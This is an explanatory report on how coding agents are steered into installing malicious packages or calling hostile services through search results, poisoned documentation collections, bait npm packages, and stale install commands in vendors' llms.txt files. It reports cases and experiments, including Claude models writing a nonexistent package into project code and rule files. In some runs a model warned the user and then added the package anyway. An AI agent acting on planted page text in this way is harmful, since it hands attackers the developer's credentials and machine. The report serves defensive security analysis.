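# Supply-chain attacks through web search results consumed by LLM agents

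## How a coding agent gets from a web search to installed code

A software supply-chain attack reaches its victims through code or services that they take from other people. A developer fetches and runs the hostile code, believing it is useful, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the developer's computer. Coding agents now do some of this fetching. A coding agent is a language model that can read and write files, run commands and use tools to finish a programming task. When it gets stuck, it can search the web, and the pages it reads can determine which code it installs. Anyone who controls one of those pages, or a package name that the page mentions, therefore has a possible route onto the machine where the agent works.

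Earlier programming assistants completed a line or drafted a comment. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that agents carry out multi-step tasks from a high-level instruction, without a person stepping in. The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, runs the model's tool calls, returns the results and decides which calls need a person's approval. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way. This division matters for security. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) found that the same model caught an attack in one harness but installed the malicious code in another.

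### Packages and registries

Programmers rarely write all the code a program needs. To read a PDF file or query a database, they add a package, which is ready-made code that somebody else maintains. A program's dependencies are the outside code it needs and the remote services it calls over the internet, for instance to look up exchange rates.

A package manager installs packages by name from servers called registries. Python programmers commonly use the package manager pip and the registry PyPI; for JavaScript, npm is the name of both a package manager and a registry. npm describes its public registry as a database of packages, each made up of software and metadata. Given a short command containing a package's name, the package manager downloads that package and every other package it depends on, directly or indirectly. Zimmermann and colleagues, cited by Bagmar and Saraf, found that a person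 installing an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 third-party packages and 39 maintainers.

According to npm's *About public packages*, any user can also publish a package that anyone can download. Some package names have the publisher's name as a prefix. A name without this prefix doesn't show who published the package, and if the name exists, the package manager installs whatever its owner has published under it.

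### From the error to the running code

For example, a developer might ask an agent to make a small Python program export its reports as PDF files. The agent writes the code and runs it, but Python stops with an error because a component is missing. So far, the agent has worked only from the developer's request, the project's own files, and a few lines of error text from software already on the machine. An outside attacker has had no part in any of this. Agents also seem wary of installation advice in error messages. When Bagmar and Saraf planted a package name in one, the agent refused to install it in every run, with every combination of model and harness they tested.

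The model turns the error into a search query. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the query goes to Anthropic's own search service, which may run up to eight searches to refine it and then returns page titles and addresses, without the pages' contents. The search provider controls the order of the results, and the titles come from the page owners, who may be anybody. As of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default searches an index of web results that OpenAI maintains and does not fetch live pages. OpenAI expects this to reduce exposure to planted instructions but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

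Next the agent opens a page. In Claude Code, it does this by giving the fetch tool an address and a question about the page. The tool downloads the page, converts it to simple text, cuts it off at a fixed length and passes it to a small, fast model, which answers the question. The page's owner controls all the text that the small model answers from. For most fetches the main model receives only the answer, an arrangement Anthropic calls "lossy by design". The answer probably omits some hostile wording, but also much of what might make a careful reader suspicious of the page. It is likely to include a package name, because the question asks for that kind of detail.

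Out of this answer the model produces an install command with a name in it. Nobody outside controls the model, but here the page supplied the candidate. (The name can also come from the model's memory, and models sometimes invent packages that do not exist.)

The command goes to the harness, which handles it according to the approval settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, a person must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions instead. Interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode unless the user or organisation has chosen otherwise. By default, the classifier lets an agent install packages that the project's own files already list, and it blocks commands that download a script and run it directly. Neither rule covers installing a package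 whose name the agent has just found on a web page, so the classifier has to judge that command on other grounds. It doesn't receive the page's text, because Anthropic strips the results of tool calls from the requests that Claude Code sends to the classifier to prevent hostile text from swaying it directly.

Codex combines an approval policy with a sandbox that limits what commands can technically reach. By default, commands have no network access and Codex asks before running one that needs it, so it can't download a package from a public registry until somebody approves the command. In the cloud version, a setup phase installs the specified dependencies with the network on, and the agent then works offline by default. Bagmar and Saraf describe the moment before a developer presses enter as an incidental safeguard, because the developer may notice an odd registry address or a misspelled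 name. But if the package name is well chosen and the page looks plausible, the developer has little to notice, and approval may offer little protection.

After the install is approved, the package manager requests the package by name from the registry and downloads it with its dependencies. Whoever registered the name decides what those files contain.

Installing a package often involves more than copying files. According to pip's *Secure installs*, pip by default makes no checks against remote tampering, and installing with it involves running arbitrary code from the package. Some packages come as pre-built archives, which pip only unpacks. Others come as source code, which pip builds by running a program written by the package's author, with the user's own permissions. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* cites Christopher Ariza's finding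 that 454 of the top 1,000 packages on PyPI still ship the older type of build script.

npm has recently closed its version of this door. Since version 12, which came out in July 2026, the scripts that a dependency brings along for installation no longer run unless the user allows them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) sets out. But a package's code also runs when a program loads it, and pre-built archives are no help there. In April 2026 a malicious release of lightning, a Python package for machine learning, started a hidden background process as soon as a program imported it. A malicious release of another package, litellm, had gone further in March: its code ran every time Python started, whether or not anyone had imported the package, and sent cloud credentials to the attacker's server.

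An agent loads a new package soon after installing it, because it reruns the PDF export to check whether the error is gone. The package then executes inside the developer's program and can reach whatever the agent can reach, unless a sandbox restricts it. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, the agent's process inherited the developer's whole environment, including API keys and cloud credentials. The export may well work, since a package can do its advertised job while stealing keys, and in that case the agent has no failure to report.

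Bagmar and Saraf set three conditions for a secure installation: the package comes from a trusted registry, its name matches what the developer needs, and the version has no known unpatched vulnerability. They found that agents don't routinely verify any of these. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee safety. The malicious litellm release would probably have met all three on its first day, since it had the right name and nobody had yet published a warning.

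### The attacker outside the machine

The attacker considered here can publish web pages, register package names or web addresses, and put any content in them. They have no access to the user's machine or project files, or to the model. Lee and colleagues describe a similar attacker in their threat model, a passive adversary who waits for the user or the agent to retrieve something from a source the adversary controls.

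This position is weak in some respects. The attacker usually cannot choose the victim, does not see the task, and depends on the search provider to show the page. But nearly anyone can attack this way, and one page can reach every agent that runs into the same error. The attackers behind the litellm release had more power because they could publish under the name of a genuine, trusted package.

An attack from this position can end in three ways. In one, the agent installs a malicious package, as in the example above, and the harm begins at installation or first use.

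An attacker can also run a fraudulent remote service. The agent writes a program that sends requests to an address the attacker owns, perhaps because a page presented that address as the official one. The agent installs no hostile code, but when the program runs, possibly months later and on other people's machines, the attacker receives whatever it sends, such as customer data, access keys or payments.

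Finally, the page may contain an instruction that the agent obeys. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. The harm then happens during the session and can be anything the agent's tools allow, including installing a package, so this category partly overlaps with the others.

Attacks that give an agent false facts and attacks that give it commands need separate treatment because different defences apply. An agent that installs a malicious package or calls a fraudulent service may be working on the user's task throughout, misled by a false fact on a page. A filter that looks for smuggled commands would find none on that page. A scanner for malicious packages can't help when an agent reads an instruction and emails a file to a stranger, because there is no package to scan.

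### Other ways in

Web retrieval brings in text during the task, from pages that nobody on the user's side selected beforehand. In training-data poisoning, the attacker plants material that shapes the model itself before any task begins. Hostile repository files arrive with the project, as in the experiments by Bagmar and Saraf, where the attacker edits the setup documentation that a user asks the agent to follow. Rule files such as AGENTS.md give an agent standing guidelines for a project, and users commonly download them ready-made from code-sharing platforms and marketplaces (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*). Agent skills are reusable instructions that stay in force across sessions and enter the agent's context as trusted guidance (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, *Trust Me, Import This*).

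Findings about one route may not hold for another. Bagmar and Saraf think that agents stop scrutinising an instruction when it reaches them through a project file that looks trustworthy. Agents may or may not give a stranger's web page the same trust.

### Roots before 2025

Attackers were exploiting package names long before agents installed packages. In typosquatting, they register a name that is easily mistaken for a real one and wait for people to mistype or misremember the real name. Bagmar and Saraf cite a measurement by Tschacher, who counted 45,334 installations of such packages in two weeks across the package managers for Python, JavaScript and Ruby. According to npm's *Threats and Mitigations*, npm can detect lookalike names and block their publication. An agent that copies a name from a page does not mistype it, so a wrong name has to come from the page or from the model's own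 output.

Many companies keep private packages on their own registry. In a dependency confusion attack, the attacker publishes a package with the exact name of a private one on the public registry and waits for a misconfigured build to fetch the public copy, according to SLSA (2024), a supply-chain security project. Alex Birsan publicised the method in February 2021. Willison (2021), summarising Birsan's account at the time, reported that it had led to over $130,000 in bug bounties. Willison also pointed out that pip has an option that checks a private and a public registry together and installs whichever copy has the higher version number. npm advises companies to put their own prefix on private package names.

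The other root is research on language models. Until 2023, most work on prompt injection assumed that the person typing to the model was the attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the user is innocent and the hostile text is in something the model retrieves. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications built on GPT-4. Text on a web page could steer Bing Chat even when a person reading the page couldn't see it. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions because the model receives both as text in the same stream. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code.

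In 2023 that was largely an analogy. A search chatbot could mislead its user or try to coax out personal details, but it had no command line. Greshake and colleagues expected the danger to grow as systems gained autonomy and lost human oversight. The makers of coding agents now give similar warnings. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection, stolen code or secrets, and malware among the risks of enabling internet access.

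## How hostile pages and packages reach the agent's search results

An attacker's page has no effect until a search tool returns it and the agent opens it. Search tools return only a few pages, so most hostile pages probably never reach an agent. Those that do tend to answer a question that few legitimate pages answer, or to be hosted on a website that search services already rank highly.

### From a long task to a short list of pages

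*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines ten products that combine web search with a language model, including ChatGPT's search function and Perplexity. It divides the process into three phases. First, the model decides whether it needs the web and, in at least eight of the ten products, rewrites the user's request as one or more queries. Then a search service fetches candidate pages, which the product may score and reorder. Finally, the model writes an answer from the remaining pages. A coding agent goes through much the same phases but may finish with an install command.

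*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the models' search queries had fewer than 15. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. Some of the new words in later queries came from the results of earlier ones, so a page in the first set of results may influence what the model searches for next, even if the model never uses that page in its answer.

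Models differ widely in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues gave several models the same 1,000 ordinary chat prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A coding agent's queries are probably narrower, since they tend to contain a product name or a line from an error message.

Each search returns a short list of results. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), a study of how agents choose among results, requested ten results per query from the commercial search service Tavily and received 8.83 on average. The search tool in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) returned at most ten. The agent then decides which results to open based on very little text. Claude Code receives only titles and URLs, and the agents in *ReThinker* (2026) receive URLs with short extracts.

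Amani and colleagues found that each platform's search engine strongly favoured particular domains. Chen and colleagues compared the links that such products returned with Google's results and found that most of the products leaned towards highly ranked websites. ChatGPT's share of links to authoritative sites was nearly 50% higher than Google's. This preference hinders an attacker with a newly registered domain much more than one who opens a free account on GitHub, a highly ranked site where anyone can publish. Publishing on GitHub can also get an attacker's page past a domain allow-list, which confines an agent's searches to approved sites, if GitHub is one of those sites.

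A hostile page is also easier to rank when it has few competitors. A page about installing a well-known library has to outrank the official documentation, years of tutorials and thousands of forum answers. A product released last week may have only an announcement and a handful of posts, and its genuine site has had no time to collect the links and visits that search engines use as signs of quality. If the query also names an operating system or a particular error, there may be no legitimate page that answers it, and the search tool will still return whatever comes closest. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) put test pages for 56 tasks on the public web. An agent searching through Bing retrieved 46 of them, and the other ten lost to public pages with similar titles.

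### A fake installer at the top of Bing's suggestions

OpenClaw is an open-source personal AI assistant that quickly became popular. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in late January 2026 and took its present name three days later. By 2 February, when people were searching for a name only a few days old, attackers had put fake OpenClaw installers on GitHub.

In *Malware, from the Outside!*, the security company Huntress describes an infection it investigated. A user searched Bing for a Windows version of OpenClaw, and the top suggestion from Bing's AI search linked directly to a newly created GitHub repository. The user downloaded the installer and ran it. Huntress received an alert about the machine on 9 February.

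The installer delivered several information stealers, programs that collect passwords, login cookies and similar data. One was the well-known Vidar. It also installed GhostSocks, which routes an attacker's internet traffic through the victim's computer so that a login with stolen credentials seems to come from the victim. Security software on the machine quarantined many of the files. The same repository had instructions for Mac users that led to another stealer, AMOS.

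The fake installers were available from 2 to 10 February. Huntress reported the repositories and accounts, and GitHub took them down within eight hours. On 11 February a close imitation of the main repository appeared under a new account.

Checking the source code would not have helped the user much, because most of it was legitimate code copied from a Cloudflare project and had nothing to do with the program offered for download. The attackers had also created a GitHub organisation with a matching name, which made the repository look more official than one under a personal account. Huntress thinks an experienced person would have noticed that the Mac instructions fetched a file from an unrelated organisation, but that a language model could easily mistake the repository for a real installer.

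That last point is a prediction, because the victim was a person and Huntress does not report any agent that followed the link. Huntress reports no other victims, but thinks more people would very probably have fallen for the installer if GitHub had not removed it so quickly. It also concludes that putting the malware on GitHub was enough to get it into Bing's AI results. However, Huntress saw only the suggestion, not how Bing ranked results, so the repository may have reached the top for other reasons, such as a shortage of pages about OpenClaw on Windows. The case does establish that a deployed AI search product put malware first for an ordinary installation query. A coding agent that used the same search could have received the same link.

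Huntress had seen a related campaign in December 2025. ChatGPT and Grok let users share a conversation as a web page on the chatbot's own site. Attackers used this feature and manipulated search results to trick people into downloading AMOS. As with OpenClaw, victims landed on a reputable domain that hosted the attackers' content.

Attackers have kept using new names in this way. After Anthropic accidentally exposed internal source code for Claude Code in 2026, fake GitHub repositories claiming to contain the leak appeared within 24 hours, according to Trend Micro. They also delivered Vidar and GhostSocks, and were part of an operation that had imitated more than 25 software brands since February. Netskope's *OpenClaw's Hologram* (2026) described a second wave of fake OpenClaw installers in May, this time built to steal credentials from over 250 browser extensions for cryptocurrency wallets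 and password managers.

### How much hostile content search filters stop

AI search may be harder to fool than the Huntress case suggests. Chen and colleagues tested nine AI search products against black-hat search engine optimisation, which means breaking a search engine's rules to push a site up its rankings. One example is a link farm, a large network of poor-quality sites that link to each other to look important. The researchers collected 1,000 pairs of a query and a manipulated site that had succeeded on Google, then ran each query three times through each product. On average, the products kept 99.78% of the manipulated sites out of the references in their final answers.

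Most of the filtering took place during retrieval. Among the attacks that got as far as a search, 98.2% failed because the site was missing from the results. This seems to be in large part because the model rewrites the query, while the older techniques tune a page to particular search words. When the researchers sent the rewritten queries to Google, 98.16% no longer brought up the manipulated site.

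This is good evidence that bulk search spam works poorly on AI search, but it is weaker evidence about the pages that should worry users of coding agents.

Some of the effect comes from how the sites were selected. Chen and colleagues chose websites that Google had ranked highly for a given query, so a search engine with a different index would probably miss many of them even without any special defence. The 99.78% also includes cases in which the product never searched. ChatGPT stopped 75.8% of the queries at this stage, but in about seven out of ten of those cases it had mistaken the query for a statement and answered from memory. That does not protect an agent that needs to search for current installation instructions.

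The spam was also a poor match for the queries. The researchers used either terms connected with illegal goods and services or trending search terms unrelated to the page's content, and the models often dropped such pages because they did not fit the question. A page about installing a new package does fit a question about how to install it, whether or not the package is safe. Most of the tests also used models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, that were already old when the study came out in March 2026, and newer models may do better or worse.

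In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues wrote pages for AI search. They set up 450 websites promoting invented brands, with seven kinds of tailoring and two kinds of comparison page, and asked the products for recommendations. Two kinds of tailoring did much better than the untailored pages, with at least double their share of the successful placements in several products. However, the queries restricted the search to a domain that the researchers controlled, so the test pages competed only with one another. The results therefore don't show how often any of them would beat the rest of the web. The ChatGPT and Gemini models refused to open the test addresses.

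*Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) observed AI search products quoting malicious content and citing malicious websites. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that a preference for highly ranked domains could backfire if attackers abuse a reputable site. The fake OpenClaw installer closely fits that warning. It was on topic, sat on a trusted domain and had few competing results, so the filters that stop ordinary spam had little to detect.

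### Poisoned manuals in a fixed collection

Some coding tools search a stored collection of documents instead of using a public search engine. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds the stored documents most similar to the user's request and adds them to the model's prompt. A company might fill the collection with manuals and code examples, many of them copied from the web.

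*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) studies an attacker who wants the model to recommend a malicious package. The attacker can upload packages to public registries and publish documents in places that the collection's owner is likely to copy, such as GitHub or Stack Overflow, but cannot change or delete documents already in the collection. They don't know exactly what users will ask, though they can study large numbers of similar questions. They also have no access to the internals of the retriever or the model. The victim is a programmer who accepts the model's suggestion, installs the package and runs the code without checking it.

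The researchers built document collections for Python, Rust and JavaScript from public code datasets and split the documents into pieces. A retriever compared each piece with the question and passed the ten closest to the model. An attack counted as successful if the model's code imported the attacker's chosen package. The threat model assumes that somebody then installs and runs the package, but the experiment did not test this.

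Success rates exceeded 50% for some popular libraries, including the Python charting tools matplotlib and seaborn, but varied widely between models. For matplotlib, the attacker's package appeared in 68% of answers from GPT-4o mini, 27% from DeepSeek-V3 and 3% from GPT-4 Turbo. The seaborn figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests a small test of about 15 questions. In that test, two of the models imported the researchers' package in 53% of their answers even when its name contained the word "malware".

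Claude 3.5 Sonnet was especially vulnerable in Rust, where it imported the attacker's package in at least half of its answers for each of the five libraries tested and in 96% for one of them. JavaScript was much harder to attack, with none of the six main models going above 17% for any library. Misspelt package names generally worked poorly because the models tended to correct them and made fewer of the human slips that typosquatting relies on.

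The study's best-known finding is that poisoning 0.01% of the collection can be enough. Ye and colleagues varied the amount of poison for matplotlib and found that the success rate began to rise once poisoned documents made up more than 3% of those that mentioned the library. At that point, the poisoned documents were 0.01% of the whole collection, most of which was about other things. The attacker therefore had to compete with the documents about matplotlib, and the size of the rest of the collection mattered much less. This test used DeepSeek-V3, on which the standard attack reached a 27% success rate, so the 0.01% figure and the success rates above 50% come from different experiments.

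With the standard amount of poison, 0.15% of the collection, an average of more than seven of the ten documents retrieved for a matplotlib question were the attacker's. This result depends on how the test was set up. The retriever ranked documents only by their similarity to the question, ignoring who had published them and how many other sites linked to them, and the collection stayed the same throughout.

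A live search engine considers reputation, filters spam, and may reorder the results several times. Its index changes constantly as other people publish pages. The attacker usually can't see which retrieval model it uses, and an attack prepared for one model can work less well on another. For the Python library pandas, the success rate with GPT-4o mini fell from 36% to between 1% and 30% when Ye and colleagues switched to retrievers for which they had not prepared the attack. They acknowledge that real systems search far larger collections than theirs and that reordering may weaken the attack.

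An attacker targeting live search can put a new page on the web within minutes and try again when a site removes it, as GitHub did with the fake OpenClaw installers within hours of a report. To get a document into a fixed collection, the attacker has to wait for the collection's owner to copy it, but it may then stay there until somebody notices.

Ye and colleagues also report misleading two real coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They give no success rates for either, because large-scale testing was difficult. Their Copilot example relied on manipulated reference documents. At the time of their study, they knew of no real attack of this kind.

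### Documentation that agents share

Context Hub is an open-source tool that gives coding agents API documentation. Andrew Ng, who introduced it, asked whether there should be a Stack Overflow where coding agents could share what they learn. Contributors propose documents through GitHub, and the project's maintainers accept them. Agents then request documents by name.

An agent that asks Context Hub for the guide to a payment service receives that one guide, whereas a web search would give it several pages to compare. An attacker therefore only has to get the maintainers to accept one malicious document, without having to outrank other pages.

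Shmueli (2026), in *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, wrote and tested two poisoned guides, one for the payment service Stripe and one for Plaid, which connects programs to bank accounts. Each guide contained instructions to use an extra package that did not exist and to add it to CLAUDE.md, the rule file that Claude Code reads in later sessions. Shmueli ran three of Anthropic's Claude models in an isolated environment, 80 times each, and checked the files they produced.

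| Model | Wrote the fake package into the project's code or package list | Added it to the project's rules | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 runs | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

Haiku, the smallest of the three models, adopted the package every time and never flagged anything odd. In some runs, Sonnet warned the user about the package but still wrote it into the project. Opus, the largest, kept the package out of the code in every run, but in the Stripe test it added the package to the project's rules file in 15 of 40 runs. Developers usually share that file along with the project's code, so a later agent, perhaps a weaker one, could read the rule and act on it.

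Shmueli observed agents writing a package name into files, but the rest of the attack is inferred. He served the guides from his own disk and uploaded nothing to Context Hub, so the test does not show that the maintainers would have accepted them. Acceptance is plausible, because he found that the maintainers often merged new documentation within hours while proposed security fixes waited without review. The package did not exist, so nobody installed it. For harm to follow, an attacker would have to register the name and a developer would have to run the usual install command.

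The prompts may also have made the agents more compliant by telling them to look up the documentation before writing code and to follow its setup steps. A user might well give similar instructions, but the rates could be lower when an agent finds the same guide during a web search. Shmueli also has a professional, and possibly commercial, interest in the result because he develops LAP, an alternative to Context Hub that accepts no community documents. He discloses this, and his detection method, an exact search for the package name, left little room for judgement.

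Context7, another source of documentation for agents, had the same weakness as Context Hub. In February 2026, Noma Security disclosed that Context7 had passed on attackers' text through a feature for custom rules. Upstash, which makes Context7, published a fix on 23 February.

### Packages built as bait

Real attackers have also published packages with documentation that seems to be written for agents. In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, Vladimir Pezo (2026) of the security company ReversingLabs describes one such campaign, which the company calls PromptMink. Pezo counts more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months, most of them on npm and aimed at cryptocurrency developers.

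The packages came in two layers. A bait package offered useful functions and contained no malicious code. Most of its many dependencies were popular and genuine, but one or two contained malicious code. Installing the bait also installed these malicious packages, which searched the machine for wallet credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. Later versions could also copy whole projects and leave the attackers a way to log in again.

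Keeping the malicious code in a separate package helped the bait package stay online. In October 2025, npm removed one of the malicious packages after ReversingLabs detected it. The attackers published a replacement with the same code that day and made the bait depend on it instead. The bait kept its download history and documentation. An agent that later found the bait and read its code would have seen nothing wrong, because the code that carried out the theft was in the dependency.

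Pezo found two traces of agents using the bait. In January 2026 a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that it had created a cryptocurrency token and that a package from the campaign, @solana-launchpad/sdk, had a function it needed. On 28 February a change to the automated trading program openpaw-graveyard added the same package. The project's public record lists Claude Opus as a co-author of that change. The package brought in a malicious one, @validate-sdk/v2, which Pezo says exposed users' wallets to the attackers. He does not report a theft from anyone who used the program.

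There is good evidence that a coding agent helped add the bait to a real project, but it is less clear whether the agent chose it. A co-author line records that Claude helped write the change, but a person may have named the package or approved it. Zora's post is the bot's own account of its work, though it does give a reason for the choice.

Pezo also argues that the attackers were targeting coding agents. He cites the number of packages and their documentation, which praises each package so highly that a model could take it for an ideal match. He suggests that attackers can test such text on a model before publishing it, which they can't easily do with human victims. These inferences are reasonable, but the same documentation would attract a hurried programmer. The report states that the packages fooled agents more often than people but gives no figures for either group. ReversingLabs sells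 tools for detecting malicious packages, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

ReversingLabs links the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group tied to the North Korean state, based on similar clues: the hosting service, the structure of the servers that received stolen data, the focus on cryptocurrency and the months of work on a single package. Several of these features also appear in other campaigns that researchers have attributed to North Korea. The company considers the evidence strong, and much of it is hard to explain as coincidence, but another group could imitate some of these features.

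It is also unknown how either agent found the package. They could have found it through a web search, npm's search page, another project's code or a person's suggestion. Pezo's evidence is a forum comment and a record of changed files, neither of which includes a search query or search results.

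## Package names that nobody owns

The attackers behind PromptMink built their own packages and wrote persuasive documentation for them. Attackers can sometimes exploit existing install instructions instead. A company's documentation may mistakenly include a command to install a package that doesn't exist, or a language model may invent a plausible package name. The install command fails while the name is unregistered, but anyone can register it on a public registry, and the same command then installs whatever the new owner has uploaded.

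### How a manual comes to name a missing package

The causes are mostly mundane. *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) lists projects that a company renamed without updating the documentation, abandoned projects, typos, incorrect pasted lines, and names that an AI system invented while helping to draft the text. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* adds packages that have moved elsewhere and packages that don't exist yet.

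Web addresses can also lose their owners. A domain lapses when its owner stops paying for it. Hosting companies such as Vercel and Netlify give customers addresses under the company's own domain, and once a customer abandons a project, someone else may be able to claim its address. If an old manual still tells users to download a setup script from such an address, the new owner decides what the script does.

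Agents probably make people's machines run these mistaken install commands more often and more quickly, with less chance that anyone checks the package name first. Heaton argues that the mistakes were always harmless before agents, because a developer who got an error would look for the real package, whereas an agent runs the command. That seems only partly right. While the name is unclaimed, an agent gets the same error and can also look for the real package. Once somebody has claimed the name, a developer who copies the command from the manual installs the hostile package just as an agent would.

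Agents don't often add new packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, written by agents in four programming languages. The agents imported outside libraries in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency in only 1.3%, or about 350. Agents probably install more packages than this, since a pull request shows only what remained in the finished change, and an agent may install and discard several packages along the way. The agents specified a version for three quarters of the dependencies they added. This is generally good practice, but it gives little protection against a stranger who owns the package name, because the owner also chooses the version numbers.

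### A scan of 6,214 corporate domains

Some websites publish a file named llms.txt for language models to read. According to Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the web, the file has a title, a one-paragraph summary and a list of the site's important pages, each with a short note, so that a model doesn't have to work through the site's HTML. Many sites add a fuller version, llms-full.txt. On a software company's site, these files often include installation commands.

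No standards body has adopted the llms.txt format, according to *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site. But Google gave it some encouragement in May 2026 by adding a check for llms.txt to Lighthouse, its tool for auditing websites.

In August 2026, Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli start-up, reported on what such files tell agents to install. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) summarises the work. The researchers checked 6,214 working domains owned by large technology firms, defence contractors and Fortune 500 companies, and found 8,265 of the files. Of these, 120 files, each on a different site, pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain.

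That is 1.9% of the domains. The share among sites that publish a file could be a little higher, because some of the domains may not have had one. If no site had more than two files, the share can't exceed 2.9%. The missing packages covered six registries, for Python, JavaScript, Ruby, .NET, Rust and PHP. The free web addresses included expired domains and abandoned addresses at four hosting companies.

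The researchers then registered a few of the free names and published harmless packages under them. When run, each package contacted the researchers' server and reported which programs had started the installation. 三村 reports that the researchers took no data and left nothing on the machines. They have withheld the companies' names while repairs continue.

Within an hour, a response came from inside a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed from start-ups and other Fortune 500 companies. Records of which program had started which showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. None of the three makers had answered requests for comment when the news came out.

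Reports of the study differ on some numbers. Tom's Hardware and 三村 both give 8,565 files, which differs from Schneier's figure by one digit, so someone may have miscopied it. Tom's Hardware reports 237 bad references, while Heaton reports 227 installation commands, which could be a narrower category. Tom's Hardware and 三村 both say the first response came at four minutes, and 三村 says a second Fortune 500 company followed within the hour.

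Pandex also ran laboratory tests with five configurations of leading models and two command-line agents. In some tests, the task mentioned only a vendor's name. The agents found the vendor's documentation on their own and installed a package under one of the unregistered names. So a user doesn't have to point the agent to the file, or even know that it exists.

In an interview that Schneier quotes, Hertz said that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them", and that the people supervising them don't either. This fits what Bagmar and Saraf observed when they planted package names in different places. Their agents refused a name in an error message but trusted setup documentation much more.

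Hertz also distinguishes the problem from prompt injection. The company writes the instruction itself, with no attacker involved, and the instruction can be harmless until another party claims the package or domain. Restricting the agent to reputable sites doesn't help, because the command is on the company's own site.

### A name that someone had already claimed

The Pandex researchers found that another party had already claimed a package name that matched a command in Clerk's documentation for agents. Clerk is a company whose service handles logins for other people's applications. Its documentation mentioned the command by its short name, but the command came in a package with a different name, and Clerk did not own the npm package that matched the short name.

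This matters because when a user gives npm's helper program npx a command that isn't on the machine, npx fetches a package of that name from the registry and runs it. 三村 describes how a third party had registered the matching name and uploaded code that sent information about the machine to an outside server. After a warning, Clerk changed its documentation, which now states which official package the command should come from.

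The new version of npm that blocks installation scripts by default would not necessarily help here, since npx exists to run the package's code.

The Clerk case is the best evidence that outsiders claim names of this kind and publish code under them that does more than report an installation. The new owner's motive is less clear. Details about a machine are useful for planning a larger theft, but bug bounty hunters collect similar details to prove that a test package ran. The owner may also have picked the name without having seen Clerk's documentation.

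Schneier expects attackers to exploit the weakness and compares the likely result to SolarWinds, the 2020 attack in which intruders hid code in a software company's updates. Customers trusted the source of the code in both cases, but the scale is very different. SolarWinds sent the tainted update to thousands of customers, whereas a stale line in a manual reaches only those whose agents need that package. To reach many victims, an attacker would have to find a stale name in widely used documentation. Pandex's few dozen responses suggest that a handful of names would reach only a modest number of victims, though that could be enough for an attacker who wants access to one large company.

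### Did the agents read llms.txt?

The Pandex experiment is better evidence that agents installed what was named in llms.txt than that they read the file. News reports generally present it as proof of both.

An operating system records which program started which. If Claude Code opens a command line and the command line starts pip, a package that runs code during installation can read that chain. A coding agent in the chain is good evidence that the agent issued the command, and much better evidence than a download count, which includes every automated copy. But the chain doesn't record where the agent got the package name.

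The package name could also have come from somewhere other than llms.txt. A company usually writes llms.txt from its existing documentation, so the same outdated command may also be in the manual, a code repository or an old tutorial. The model may have learned the command in training, the user may have pasted it into the request, or the project's own files may have listed the package. A name that is unclaimed on the public registry might also belong to one of the company's private packages, in which case an installation on the company's own machines could be dependency confusion.

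The four-minute response also needs caution. Registry mirrors and security companies automatically download newly published packages, and some scanners run them. Such a system could call back within minutes, possibly from a large company's network. This explanation would be unlikely if the chain of programs included a coding agent. Schneier writes that the chains revealed coding agents but doesn't say how many of the responses involved one.

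The vendors' server logs could help settle the matter. If an agent requested llms.txt from a vendor and a machine at the same company installed the package a minute later, the file would be the obvious source. This test would miss some cases, because Codex by default searches an index that OpenAI maintains and could use a stored copy of a page without sending the vendor's server a request at the time.

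General evidence from server logs suggests that llms.txt files are rarely read. The largest study is Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites*. According to Common Crawl's summary, it found that 28% of 137,210 domains published an llms.txt file and that 97% of those files were never read. By that count, only about 1,150 of about 38,000 files had a reader. Semrush, a marketing software company, watched one site's logs for two months and saw no visits from four well-known AI crawlers, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

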